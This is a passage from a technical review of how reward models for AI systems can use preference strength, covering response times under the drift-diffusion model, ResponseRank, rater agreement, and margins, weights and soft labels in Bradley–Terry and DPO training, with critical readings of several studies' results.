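If no reward function in the chosen class fits the data, the method finds the closest one, weighting each pair's error by its mean response time. A pair with a strength of 0.2 takes about four times as long as one with a strength of 4, so the same error on it counts about four times as much. The fit will therefore be best for pairs with weak preferences, although response times add the most information for pairs with strong ones.

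### Choices between money now and later

Echenique and colleagues also tested their method on real choices and response times. They used an existing experiment in which 100 people each made about 141 choices between an immediate payment and $10 after a delay. For each person, they trained a separate model on 100 choices and predicted the remaining 40 or so:

| Model | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|
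| DDM with choices and times | 6.3% |
| DDM with choices alone | 7.5% |
| Log-normal race model | 12.2% |

Using response times led to about one fewer mistake in every 80 predictions. The gain is modest, but it came from real behavior, unlike the results that depended on simulated answers. It reflects better predictions of which option people chose, so the improvement in measuring how strongly they preferred it might be larger.

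About 95% of the response times fell within one standard deviation of the model's predicted mean. In a correct DDM, about 83% of times fall in that range for an indifferent person and about 75% for someone with a strong preference. So although Echenique and colleagues regard the 95% figure as a sign of accuracy, the participants' times seem to have varied less than the model predicts. One possible reason is that the model has no non-decision time. A fixed half second for reading and clicking would raise the mean without adding variation, but the model would account for the higher mean with slower, more variable deliberation.

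Adding response times also raised the estimated discount factor for almost 90% of people, meaning that they seemed more patient. Echenique and colleagues consider the new estimates more credible because the model that produced them predicted choices better. They conclude that methods based on choices alone slightly underestimate patience.

Another possible explanation is that the DDM doesn't quite fit, in which case the response times could have introduced a bias of their own. If the DDM were correct, both methods should approach the same answer as the data grow, and their differences should go in both directions. Here, the shift was in one direction for nine people out of ten.

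### Adapting to a new kind of rater

A reward model trained on one group may fail for people with different priorities, and retraining it requires new data and computing power. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, try to avoid retraining by using a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots. It reads a few of a new person's comparisons and predicts their next choice.

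Sun and colleagues first analyze a simplified transformer that is given only choices. It multiplies each past choice by the difference in the options' features, averages the results, and uses a fixed set of numbers learned in training to convert the average into a prediction. But this average doesn't grow in proportion to how much the person cares.

For example, suppose answers differ only in clarity and accuracy, and the two answers in each past comparison differ by one unit in one of these features. A person's average signed choice on a feature is 0.46 if they give it a weight of 1, and 0.995 if they give it a weight of 6. If everyone in the training data had weights near 1, the transformer would learn to multiply these averages by about 2.2. For a new person with a weight of 1 on clarity and 6 on accuracy, it would estimate weights of 1 and 2.15.

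Now suppose answer A is three units clearer and answer B is one unit more accurate. The new person prefers B, since 6 is more than 3, but the transformer predicts A. More examples don't fix the error, because the averages here are already exact. The error comes from applying a fixed multiplier to a curved relationship.

Dividing the average choice by the mean decision time removes the curve, because the ratio is proportional to the weight. The same multiplier therefore works for weights of 1 and 6. Sun and colleagues prove that with enough data, their simplified transformer can then adapt to any weights, including weights unlike those in its training data. However, the proof assumes that many people with identical preferences judge every pair. Their choices and times have to be averaged before dividing, or fast decisions will inflate the ratios.

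Sun and colleagues prove that the simplified transformer cannot adapt from binary choices alone. They describe such adaptation as fundamentally impossible even for more capable transformers, but their proof does not cover those. In the Bradley–Terry model, enough choices on sufficiently varied pairs determine a person's weights, and ordinary logistic regression can recover them. A transformer that can learn a curved conversion might therefore adapt without response times, although it could need many more examples.

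The researchers also tested GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on simulated data. They trained it on people from two groups and then tested it on people from those groups and from a new one. They repeated the test on the food-gamble dataset, this time with the 42 participants' actual choices and response times. For that test, they set aside a few participants as the new group and gave the model 16 examples before each prediction:

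| Data | Group | Accuracy with choices alone | Accuracy with response times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Familiar | 92.5% | 90.5% |
| Simulated | New | 69.4% | 87.5% |
| Food gambles | Familiar | 67.5% | 71.0% |
| Food gambles | New | 63.1% | 70.5% |

Response times helped much more with the new group than with familiar ones. In the simulation, they slightly reduced accuracy for familiar groups, perhaps because they add noise when choices already provide enough information. With only four examples of food gambles, the gain for the new group fell from 7.4 to 2.4 percentage points.

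The food-gamble result is encouraging because it uses real behavior, but it comes from a small number of people. Sun and colleagues also don't compare GPT-2 with a logistic regression fitted to each new person's examples. That comparison would show whether response times add information that the choices lack or mainly make the information in the choices easier for a transformer to use.

### When the boundary is unknown or varies

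All these methods assume the boundary is known, or at least the same for everyone whose data they combine. An unknown boundary does little harm if everyone shares it, because it only changes the unit of measurement. In the simulations with 11 boundaries, the orthogonal loss always had the lowest mean squared error, but in each run all the simulated raters shared one boundary.

Boundaries vary between real people. In the food-gamble data, the bandit researchers estimated boundaries from 0.72 to 2.47, with an average of 1.44. If the least and most cautious participants had equally strong preferences, the ratio would make the least cautious participant's preferences look about 3.5 times as strong. The range for snack choices was narrower, from 0.76 to 1.40, but would still produce almost a twofold difference.

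Echenique and colleagues point out that a researcher can estimate the boundary by fitting the data twice. Logistic regression on the choices gives the weights multiplied by the boundary, and their own loss gives the weights divided by it. A company could do this for each rater who has judged enough pairs, though the logistic estimate will be unreliable if nearly all of those pairs are lopsided.

### When the non-decision time is wrong

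The bandit researchers found that leaving the non-decision time in the recorded response times had little effect on how often the system picked the best option. Adding the same amount to every response time lowers all the ratios, but a stronger preference still has a higher ratio than a weaker one. The system can therefore often find the best option even though its estimates of preference strength are wrong.

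Their conditions were also favorable because non-decision time was short. It averaged 0.75 seconds in the food-gamble data, while an indifferent person with the average boundary would take about 2 seconds to decide. With long AI answers, reading may take much longer than deciding. Suppose a rater reads for 60 seconds and decides in 5. If the company underestimates the reading time by 10%, it will record a decision time of 11 seconds and estimate less than half the true preference strength.

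Sawarni and colleagues state that the orthogonal loss is insensitive to small errors in the non-decision time. This doesn't seem to follow from the formula. The loss corrects errors in the predicted time t, but a wrong non-decision time changes the recorded time T as well. If both are too long by the same amount, T − t stays the same and nothing offsets the error in r·t. The loss is then lowest at

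r = r\* · T\* / (T\* + error)

For a true strength of 4, the mean decision time is 0.25. An error of 0.05 reduces the estimate to 3.33, the same as with the naive loss. Calculating t from an accurate r0 still gives an estimate of only 3.2. Training a better model of response times doesn't help either, because it can learn that long answers take longer but not how much of that time raters spend deciding.

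### When people don't follow the DDM

There is less evidence on how these methods perform when the DDM itself is wrong. The method from Echenique and colleagues still works if the starting point varies around zero, because this doesn't change the ratio of average choice to mean time. It can also fit other models, such as the log-normal race, if the researcher knows the right formula for that ratio. But they don't test how badly the DDM version fails on data from another process. Neither the bandit study nor Sawarni and colleagues could test this in their simulations, because both generated every response time from a DDM.

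The payment and food-gamble results suggest that the methods can tolerate some departure from the model when people make quick choices. None of these studies used response times from people comparing AI answers. A useful first test would train one reward model on choices alone and another on choices and response times from the same raters, then compare both with a separate measure of preference strength. A test of prediction accuracy alone could miss the main benefit, better estimates of preference strength, or miss distortions in those estimates caused by reading time.

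## Ranking comparisons by strength

Estimators built on the drift-diffusion model (DDM) require the number of seconds a rater spent deciding, so an error in the assumed reading time distorts their estimates of preference strength. Kaufmann and colleagues developed ResponseRank, which uses only the relative speed of a rater's choices. They also tested it on real comparisons of AI answers, using the time raters took.

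### How ResponseRank works

The method has four steps:

1. Divide the comparisons into strata, groups in which a faster choice should mean a stronger preference. A stratum might hold all the comparisons from one rater.
2. Sort each stratum from the fastest choice to the slowest.
3. Put an anchor with a fixed score of zero at the end of each ranking.
4. Calculate the reward model's score gap for each comparison (the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's), and adjust the model to make the rankings more probable.

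Another signal can replace response time if it also puts the comparisons within a stratum in order of strength.

The probability of a ranking comes from the Plackett–Luce model, named after Robin Plackett and Duncan Luce. It treats a ranking as a series of draws, strongest first, in which the chance of drawing a comparison is proportional to e raised to the power of its gap. For three comparisons with gaps s₁, s₂ and s₃, from fastest to slowest, the probability is

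P = e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + e^(s₃) + 1) × e^(s₂) / (e^(s₂) + e^(s₃) + 1) × e^(s₃) / (e^(s₃) + 1)

The loss is −log P. The 1 in each denominator is the anchor, since e⁰ = 1. Because the anchor comes last, minimizing the loss pushes the gaps to be positive, meaning the chosen answer scores higher than the rejected one.

Suppose a rater makes three choices in 12, 20 and 45 seconds, and the reward model currently gives them gaps of 1, 2 and 0.5. The last two columns show how strongly each method would change the gap, with a plus sign for widening it:

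| Response time | Current gap | Probability of being drawn next | Change under ResponseRank | Change under Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 seconds | 1 | 21% | +0.79 | +0.27 |
| 20 seconds | 2 | 74% | −0.32 | +0.12 |
| 45 seconds | 0.5 | 62% | +0.08 | +0.38 |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives 9.8% for the whole ranking. If the first two gaps were swapped, so that the fastest choice had the largest gap, its probability would be 18%. The Bradley–Terry loss would be the same either way. It always widens every gap, and here it would widen the slowest comparison's gap the most. ResponseRank mainly widens the gap for the fastest choice, and it narrows the second gap because the model had made it too large relative to the first.

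If a stratum contains only one comparison, the only draw is between that comparison and the anchor:

P = e^s / (e^s + 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, so the loss is the same too. A company can therefore mix comparisons that have response times with older ones that don't by putting each older one in its own stratum.

### What the order keeps and discards

The loss uses only the order of the response times within a stratum, so the result would be the same if the three choices had taken 12, 13 and 400 seconds. A rater's overall speed therefore doesn't matter, and neither does a fixed amount of reading time added to every comparison. A ten-minute phone call during a comparison can only move that comparison to the end of its ranking. Reading time still causes errors if it varies within a stratum, because a long pair of answers can then rank below a short pair for which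 the rater's preference was weaker.

The drawback of this robustness is that a difference of one second counts as much as a difference of five minutes. The Plackett–Luce model also assumes that if two gaps differ by 1, the comparison with the larger gap will rank higher 73% of the time, the same rate as for choices with a gap of 1 in the Bradley–Terry model. If response times are much noisier than choices, the loss will push the gaps together, as if the preferences were about equally strong.

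### Measuring whether a model has learned strength

Accuracy only shows how often a reward model picks the right answer. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore propose the Pearson Distance Correlation (PDC). If u is the true utility, û the model's estimate, and X and X′ two randomly chosen items, then

PDC = correlation between |u(X) − u(X′)| and |û(X) − û(X′)|

A PDC of 1 means that the estimated gaps are exactly proportional to the true ones, or would be if the same constant were added to each, and 0 means that their sizes are unrelated. For example, suppose the true gaps for three pairs are 0.2, 1 and 5. One model estimates them as 1, 1.2 and 1.1, and another as 0.4, 2 and 10. If both models get every direction right, both are 100% accurate, but the first has a PDC of only 0.16, while the second has a PDC of 1 because each of its estimates is twice the true gap.

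PDC can't replace accuracy, because it ignores direction. A model that got every preference backwards could still score 1.

It also requires the true utilities, which researchers have only in simulations. For real data, Kaufmann and colleagues suggest training a Bradley–Terry model on a whole dataset and treating its utility gaps as the truth when evaluating models trained on smaller parts of it. This could show whether a method learns faster from limited data, but it would penalize a model for learning something from response times that can't be learned even from many choices.

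### Simulated raters

In the main simulations, a randomly generated neural network determined the true utilities, and each reward model had only 50 comparisons to learn from. The researchers divided the comparisons into five strata and multiplied all the times in each by a random number, to imitate fast and slow raters. They simulated choices and times in three ways, and averaged the results over 100 runs:

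| Simulated raters | PDC, choices alone | PDC, ResponseRank | Accuracy, choices alone | Accuracy, ResponseRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.53 | 0.67 | 77.7% | 82.1% |
| Bradley–Terry choices, noisy times | 0.53 | 0.68 | 76.9% | 80.8% |
| DDM | 0.50 | 0.56 | 76.3% | 77.7% |

ResponseRank matched the choice-only model's accuracy using 61% to 83% as much data. The improvement was smallest for the DDM raters, whose response times were the noisiest. Response times don't show which item a rater prefers, so the higher accuracy suggests that learning the sizes of some gaps between items helped the model judge new pairs.

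A bad ranking was worse than no ranking. When the researchers shuffled the response times, ResponseRank did much worse than choices alone, with a PDC of 0.23 to 0.27 and an accuracy of 67% to 69%. It also did worse than choices alone when they ranked all the comparisons together, without strata.

The researchers also tried converting each response time directly into a preference strength, using the formula that had generated the times in the simulation without noise. When all strata had the same speed, this method had a slightly higher PDC than ResponseRank (0.70 against 0.66). When speeds differed between strata, its PDC fell to 0.23.

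That drop exaggerates the danger of ignoring differences in speed. The random multipliers were below 0.5 about one time in eight and above 5 about one time in nine, so tenfold differences between simulated raters were common. In the snack experiment by Milosavljevic and colleagues, by contrast, the slowest student took less than twice as long as the fastest. But ResponseRank's advantage over using choices alone doesn't depend on the multipliers, because they don't change the order within each stratum.

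A bigger limitation is that the simulations did not vary reading time. The simulated DDM raters had the same non-decision time on every comparison, and the other simulated raters had none. The simulations therefore leave out one of the main reasons response times might fail with long texts.

Kaufmann and colleagues also trained simulated robots and a simulated car with ResponseRank, using differences in the true reward as the strength signal instead of response times. When that signal had no noise, ResponseRank reached a higher final reward than Bradley–Terry in three of four tasks. But each result was an average of only five runs, and the differences were often within the margin of error.

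### The test on MultiPref

MultiPref is a dataset of 10,461 pairs of AI answers. Four of its 227 raters judged each pair, two with a graduate degree in a relevant field and two ordinary crowdworkers. Raters chose an answer or called a tie, and reported whether their preference was clear or slight. They also compared the answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and gave reasons. The recorded time covers all of this work.

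To imitate ordinary preference data, the researchers trained on one randomly selected judgment per pair. They left out ties, which made up about a quarter of the judgments. Each reward model started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, and they repeated the training 30 times with different divisions into training and test data. They compared four ways to order the comparisons:

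- **Response time:** faster choices rank higher, within strata of one rater and similar text length.
- **Stated strength:** a rater's clear preferences rank above the same rater's slight ones.
- **Agreement:** pairs on which the four raters agree more rank higher, without strata.
- **Random order:** a control that contains no information about strength.

To compute the agreement score for answers A and B, add 1 for each clear preference for A and 0.5 for each slight one, subtract the same amounts for preferences for B, and divide by four. If three raters clearly prefer A and one slightly prefers B, the score is (3 − 0.5)/4 = 0.625. The method ranks pairs only by the absolute value of this score, so this pair ranks high even if the randomly selected judgment is the one for B.

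The researchers tested the reward models on 2,000 other MultiPref pairs, counting the majority's choice as correct. They also tested them on RewardBench 2, a benchmark with different prompts and answers. Scores on RewardBench 2 tend to predict how well a reward model works in later training.

| Training method | Accuracy on MultiPref | Score on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, three passes through the data | 70.9% | 52.6% |
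| Bradley–Terry, two passes | 74.2% | 51.1% |
| ResponseRank, random order | 72.2% | 47.7% |
| ResponseRank, response time | 72.4% | 47.2% |
| ResponseRank, stated strength | 73.9% | 53.2% |
| ResponseRank, agreement | 75.4% (with half the data) | 55.6% |

Ranking comparisons by agreement raised the RewardBench 2 score by 3.0 percentage points over the main three-pass Bradley–Terry model. On MultiPref, it did better with half the training data than any other method did with all of it. Ranking by stated strength raised the RewardBench 2 score by only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41). The gain may have been small partly because raters gave many more slight preferences than clear ones, so a third of the comparisons had no partner to rank against and contributed only their direction.

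Ranking by response time did no better than a random order on either test. On RewardBench 2, it scored more than five points below the model that did not use response time.

The RewardBench 2 results are better evidence than the MultiPref results that information about strength helps, because even a random order beat the main Bradley–Terry model on MultiPref. Kaufmann and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. The third pass through the data made the Bradley–Terry model worse on MultiPref, and the ranking loss seems to limit the overfitting, perhaps because a random order pushes the gaps toward each other and keeps any of them from becoming extreme. Compared with two passes of Bradley–Terry training, stated strength had no advantage on MultiPref, and agreement had an advantage of about one point.

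### The cost of using agreement

The agreement method matched the main Bradley–Terry model's RewardBench 2 score with about 30% fewer pairs. But measuring agreement requires four judgments per pair, while the Bradley–Terry model used one, so the agreement method would need about 280 judgments for every 100 that ordinary training needs. A company might do better to spend the same money on judgments of four different pairs, but the experiment didn't test this. The researchers present agreement as a proof of concept for what ResponseRank can do with a good signal.

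The gain comes partly from how the model uses the extra judgments. Kaufmann and colleagues also converted the same agreement scores into target probabilities for the Bradley–Terry model. For example, a score of 0.5 became a 75% target probability for the chosen answer. This raised the RewardBench 2 score by 0.5 points, which was not significant, while the ranking raised it by 3.0.

The best number of comparisons per ranking also depends on the quality of the signal. With the real agreement scores, longer rankings worked better. When the researchers shuffled half of the scores, rankings of four or five comparisons did worse than Bradley–Terry, while rankings of two held up much better. They expected response times to be noisy, so they used rankings of two for them.

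### Why response time failed

Kaufmann and colleagues looked for the cause in the correlations between response time, text length and agreement, which they used as a stand-in for preference strength:

| Relation | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Time and text length, within a rater | +0.47 |
| Time and agreement, all comparisons | −0.05 |
| Time and agreement, within a rater | −0.08 |
| Time and agreement, within a rater and similar length | −0.05 |
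| Text length and agreement, within a rater | −0.07 |

Faster choices went with more agreement, as expected, but the correlation was tiny (−0.08). If the data are roughly bell-shaped, the faster of two choices by the same rater had the higher agreement about 53% of the time, so ranking by time was close to ranking at random.

Accounting for length weakened the correlation between time and agreement, because longer answers took more time and raters agreed slightly less about them. Narrower groups also leave more comparisons with no other comparison in the same group. This share was 2% when grouping by rater and rose to 42% after adding 32 length groups.

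The researchers suggest, plausibly, that the extra questions hid the time raters spent choosing. Suppose decision time has a correlation of −0.3 with preference strength, and the time spent on everything else is unrelated to strength but has three times the standard deviation of decision time. Total time would then have a correlation of only about −0.09 with strength. The extra questions could also bias the measure, because raters with a strong preference may have more to write when they explain it, and the added time would make their preference look weak.

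However, reading time, interruptions and careless clicking could produce the same weak correlation. In PreferRead, the blurred-text dataset from de Langis and colleagues, reading speed was also only weakly related to agreement, even though time spent on a form shouldn't have affected reading speed. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that removing the extra questions may not be enough to produce a stronger correlation.

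Agreement may also be the wrong standard. A rater can choose quickly because of a strong personal taste that the other three don't share, and a perfect measure of that rater's preference would then conflict with the agreement score. A more direct check, possible with MultiPref, is whether raters chose faster when they called their own preference clear rather than slight.

A better dataset would record the choice separately from the other questions. Raters would first pick an answer with one click, and the software would log the time before showing them anything else. Researchers could then compare the time to that click with the total time on the same comparisons. They would also need to measure how strongly each rater held a preference, for example by having the rater judge some pairs again days later, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. If the time to the first click predicted which choices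 raters repeated and the total time didn't, the extra questions probably made total time a poor measure. If neither did, response time may be a poor signal of preference strength for long texts.

### Agreement is not one rater's strength

Raters often agree more when their preferences are strong. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) predicted the direction of each rater's judgment in HelpSteer3 from the other raters' judgments. The rater agreed with the others 96.35% of the time when their average preference was slight, and 100% of the time when it was strong.

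But this analysis includes only cases in which the other raters all preferred the same answer. And if HelpSteer3 dropped pairs with widely differing ratings, as HelpSteer2 did, the 100% may be partly due to that filter.

Raters disagree much more in MultiPref. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that raters preferred different answers in about 39% of the dataset's pairs, even without counting pairs that had only ties and slight preferences. In 11% of all pairs, each answer had at least one rater who clearly preferred it. In a sample of the disagreements, differences in length played a part in 38% and errors in only 14%. For example, raters disagreed about whether a 356-word or a 53-word answer to a question about gold and silver necklaces was better.

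The agreement score is zero if two raters clearly prefer A and two clearly prefer B, but also if one slightly prefers A, one slightly prefers B and the other two call a tie. ResponseRank would learn a small gap in both cases, although all four raters have clear preferences in the first. Similarly, the score is 0.5 if all four slightly prefer A, or if three clearly prefer A and one clearly prefers B.

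A small gap may reasonably summarize a divided group, but it misrepresents the preference of every rater in it. Agreement may also have helped in the MultiPref experiment partly because it can be used to identify unreliable labels. When raters are split, a randomly selected judgment often contradicts the majority, and a smaller gap limits the harm from learning that judgment.

Other researchers use the same votes to measure how preferences vary between people. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* uses MultiPref's votes to estimate the share of people who prefer each answer. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) does something similar, counting a tie as half a vote for each side.

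Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model that separates preference strength from disagreement by predicting both an average score for each answer and how much raters' scores vary around it. They trained it on the stated ratings, treating a score difference of less than 0.5 as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a clear one. On MultiPref, it predicted individual raters' choices about as accurately as a Bradley–Terry model, 66.4% against 66.3%. It was better at finding pairs on which raters had clear but opposite preferences, with an area under the curve of 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. The Bradley–Terry model, with small score gaps taken as the sign of disagreement, scored 0.46.

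## How strength enters the training loss

Preference strength can be estimated from stated ratings, response times or agreement among raters. ResponseRank uses only the order of these estimates. Most other methods put the estimate for each comparison directly into the loss as a margin, a weight or a soft label. One of these can widen a score gap that another would narrow.

### Margins, weights and soft labels

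Let Δ be the reward model's score gap between the chosen and rejected answers, and let σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss is −log σ(Δ). A company can add strength to it in three ways:

- **Margin:** −log σ(Δ − m). The loss is the same as if the gap were smaller by m, so training pushes for a wider one.
- **Weight:** −w · log σ(Δ). A weight of 3 has the same effect as including the comparison three times.
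- **Soft label:** −p · log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) · log σ(−Δ). The label is no longer a certain win for the chosen answer but a probability p, between 0.5 and 1, that the rater would choose it.

The table shows how strongly each loss changes a gap of 1 and a gap of 4. A plus sign means the loss widens the gap. The last column gives the gap that training approaches if many raters judge the same pair, 80% of them choose A, and every label has the same strength.

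| Loss | Change at a gap of 1 | Change at a gap of 4 | Final gap if 80% choose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | +0.27 | +0.02 | 1.39 |
| Margin of 1 | +0.50 | +0.05 | 2.15 |
| Margin of 3 | +0.88 | +0.27 | 4.10 |
| Weight of 3 | +0.81 | +0.05 | 1.39 |
| Soft label of 0.95 | +0.22 | −0.03 | 1.21 |
| Soft label of 0.6 | −0.13 | −0.38 | 0.24 |

At a gap of 1, a margin of 3 and a weight of 3 widen the gap by similar amounts. At a gap of 4, the weight barely widens it, while the margin still widens it as much as the ordinary loss would at a gap of 1. The soft label of 0.6 narrows both gaps, because even a gap of 1 implies that raters choose A 73% of the time, above the label's 60%.

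The weight doesn't change the final gap, because it multiplies the votes for A and for B equally. It affects only how closely the model fits this pair compared with others. The margin of 3 raises the final gap to 4.10, which in the Bradley–Terry model would mean that 98% of raters choose A, so after training with margins, a company can no longer read choice probabilities from the scores.

### What each loss assumes

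A margin treats strength as a difference in reward. Lambert gives the example of two answers rated 5 and 2, which would get a margin of 3. This assumes that one rating point equals one unit of reward, although raters have no reason to space their ratings that way.

Weighting labels by preference strength makes sense if raters make fewer mistakes when their preference is strong, because the weight should reflect how much to trust each label. But a rater who cares a lot about a choice may still be unsure of it, in which case the margin should be large and the weight small.

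A soft label treats strength as a choice probability. For example, a company could use 71% for "slightly better" and 85% for "much better", the rough probabilities that the three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* implied. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) describes earlier reward models that used collected preference probabilities this way.

Probabilities are a poor scale for very strong preferences because targets of 99% and 99.99% look almost the same but correspond to gaps of 4.6 and 9.2. Margins can express that difference more easily, if the company can measure it.

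### Llama 2's margin and its removal

*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta used margins to train the reward model for its Llama 2 chatbot. Raters chose an answer and called it significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which also covered being unsure). Meta tried margins of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 for these ratings, and larger ones of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The table gives the reward model's accuracy on new comparisons of helpfulness:

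| Raters' preference | No margin | Small margins | Large margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All comparisons | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

The largest gain was 1.6 percentage points, for the clearest preferences. The average gain of half a point may be partly due to chance. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each of 14 weekly batches, so even if the test included all of them, each average would have a standard error of about 0.4 points.

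Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its benefit had diminished as the amount of data grew. This is plausible, since a reward model with more comparisons can learn more about the size of a gap from related choices. The mix of comparisons may also have mattered. During the Llama 2 project, the share of negligible preferences rose sharply as the chatbot improved, and those comparisons already had a margin of zero.

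Llama 3's training data still reflected strength in two ways. Meta removed pairs with similar answers, which is equivalent to giving them a weight of zero. For some prompts, raters also edited the chosen answer to improve it. The reward model then learned from rankings of three answers, in which the edited answer should beat the rejected one by more than the original chosen answer does.

Lambert reports that using strength has not become standard practice. Other researchers have tried to get margins without asking raters for them. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) proposes setting each margin from the reward model's confidence. This saves money, but a margin set this way can't measure how strongly a rater held the preference.

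### Margins and weights on the same data

Wang and colleagues compared margins with weights on Nvidia's HelpSteer2 comparisons. They used 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", either as the margin or as the weight. They trained on 6,766 pairs and tested the results on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs with known better answers. They also repeated the comparison with a model that they had already trained to predict how helpful raters found each answer:

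| Loss | Starting from a general language model | Starting from the helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Weight | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Weights did best in both cases, beating the ordinary loss by about one point. The researchers suggest that weights use strength more effectively because they don't require the score gap to be as large as the rating.

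A one-point gain is modest evidence, because each score has a standard error of about half a point and the researchers reported whichever checkpoint, of the several they tested, did best on RewardBench. The helpfulness model scored 93.0 before any training on comparisons, and only the weighted loss improved on that score.

When Wang and colleagues put the same margins and weights into direct preference optimization (DPO), the advantage almost disappeared. On Arena Hard, a benchmark in which an AI model judges answers to difficult prompts, ordinary DPO scored 52.8, the margin version 52.6 and the weighted version 52.9, each plus or minus about three points. Reinforcement learning with their best reward model reached 85.0. The training method therefore mattered far more than how strength entered the DPO loss.

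### Adjusting for noisy prompts

A stated rating doesn't show how noisy the judgment was. Raters may disagree about an ambiguous request even if each has a clear preference. Khorasani and colleagues therefore start from a version of the Bradley–Terry model with a scale q for each prompt:

P(rater picks A) = σ((r(A) − r(B)) / q)

The larger q is, the noisier the judgments. Choices alone reveal only the ratio, since a gap of 2 with q = 2 gives the same probability as a gap of 1 with q = 1. Their best-performing method puts both strength and q into the DPO loss:

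−log σ((Δ − m) / q)

Here Δ measures how far training has shifted the language model toward the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. The margin m is the target for Δ, set to 1, 2 or 3 depending on how strong the raters said their preference was. The parameter q determines how strongly training pushes Δ toward that target. If Δ is 1 and m is 3, the push to increase Δ is 1.96 when q = 0.5, 0.88 when q = 1 and 0.37 when q = 2.

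Estimating q is difficult because most prompts have only one pair of answers. Several comparisons for one prompt can in principle determine q if their margins don't add up, as when A beats B by 1, B beats C by 1, and A beats C by 3. Only 12 of the 22,756 prompts in the HelpSteer3 training data had suitable comparisons.

Khorasani and colleagues instead estimate q by combining information from different prompts:

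1. Divide the prompts into five groups and train five pilot models, each on four of the groups.
2. Use each pilot to calculate Δ for the group it hasn't seen.
3. Train a small network to predict q from the prompt, with higher values where Δ tends to fall short of the margin.
4. Fix these values of q and train the final language model.

The best version also divides each answer's contribution to Δ by its length, so that long answers don't produce large gaps merely because they contain more words. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in several ways on HelpSteer3. A separate reward model then compared its answers to 800 prompts with those of a model trained by ordinary DPO. In the table, a win rate above 50% means that the method beat ordinary DPO:

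| Method | Use of strength | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed margins | Margins of 1, 2 and 3 | 54.8% |
| ODPO | Margins of 0.75, 1.5 and 2.25 | 52.8% |
| MMPO | Soft labels | 45.8% |
| SimPO, adjusted for length | None | 58.9% |
| Margins adjusted for length, q = 1 | Margins of 1, 2 and 3 | 56.6% |
| Margins adjusted for length, learned q | Margins of 1, 2 and 3 | 65.3% |

On a smaller set of 400 prompts, which the researchers had used to select this version, the win rate was 68.0%. In a direct comparison, the model with a learned q beat the one with q = 1 in 57.7% of cases (95% confidence interval 54.3% to 61.0%). It also did better on AlpacaEval, which uses different prompts and a different AI judge. There it won 21.6% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo after a correction for length, while the version with q = 1 won 17.8% and ordinary DPO won 16.4%.

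Margins alone contributed much less. SimPO, which ignores stated strength, had a higher win rate on the 800 prompts than the length-adjusted margins with q = 1. The soft labels did worst, but their targets were extreme, at about 90%, 98.8% and 99.9% for the three strengths. The researchers had tried milder targets with a smaller model, but these did worse.

The learned q may reflect difficult tasks or errors in the pilot models, as Khorasani and colleagues acknowledge, rather than noise in raters' judgments. In an earlier version, they trained the network to predict how much raters' judgments varied, but its predictions correlated with the actual variation at only 0.015. A model trained with that nearly uninformative q still won 56% of comparisons with ordinary DPO on the 400 prompts. Some of the benefit may therefore come from changing the size of the training updates rather than from identifying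 noisy prompts.

The main comparisons also used only one training run per method, so the confidence intervals don't account for chance differences between runs. The five pilot models add to the compute needed for training, and the researchers didn't test whether DPO would perform as well with the same total compute.

### Weights from a weak model's confidence

A company can also take the weights from an AI model. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained small language models on a fraction of the human labels and used them to label the remaining pairs. They then trained larger models on the new labels, with this weight for each pair:

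w = 2 · (σ(s) − 0.5)

Here s is the gap between the small model's scores for the two answers. The weight is 0 when the scores are equal, 0.46 when the gap is 1, and 0.91 when it is 3.

The researchers used another reward model to measure how often the trained model's answers were preferred to those of the model before preference training. With 30% of the human labels, their method beat ordinary DPO with all the labels in seven of eight comparisons. In the eighth, on a dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, one of the models scored 69.9% with the method and 71.9% with all the human labels. In another test on similar conversations, the method scored 70.3% with 20% of the labels, against 69.7% for all of them. Each result came from a single run, so a difference that small may be due to chance.

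The method also did about 3.4 percentage points better on average than an earlier one that used a small model's labels without weights. The earlier method trained its small model differently, and its labels agreed with human choices only about 55% of the time, compared with 65% for the new method's labels. The gain therefore reflects better labels as well as weighting. The judge may also favor patterns that a small reward model learns easily, which would make AI labels look better than they are.

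These weights measure how easily a model can predict a preference from the text, not how strongly the rater held it. If a rater strongly preferred an answer for unusual reasons, the small model might predict the opposite preference or give the pair almost no weight.

### Noisy labels and confident mistakes

Giving strong labels more weight should reduce the influence of errors if those labels are more reliable. Suppose half the labels are strong, with 5% of them wrong, and half are slight, with 30% wrong. Then 17.5% of all labels are wrong. If strong labels get a weight of 3 and slight ones a weight of 1, the wrong labels have about 11% of the total weight. If the error rates were reversed, as they might be if careless clicks look like strong preferences, that share would be about 24%.

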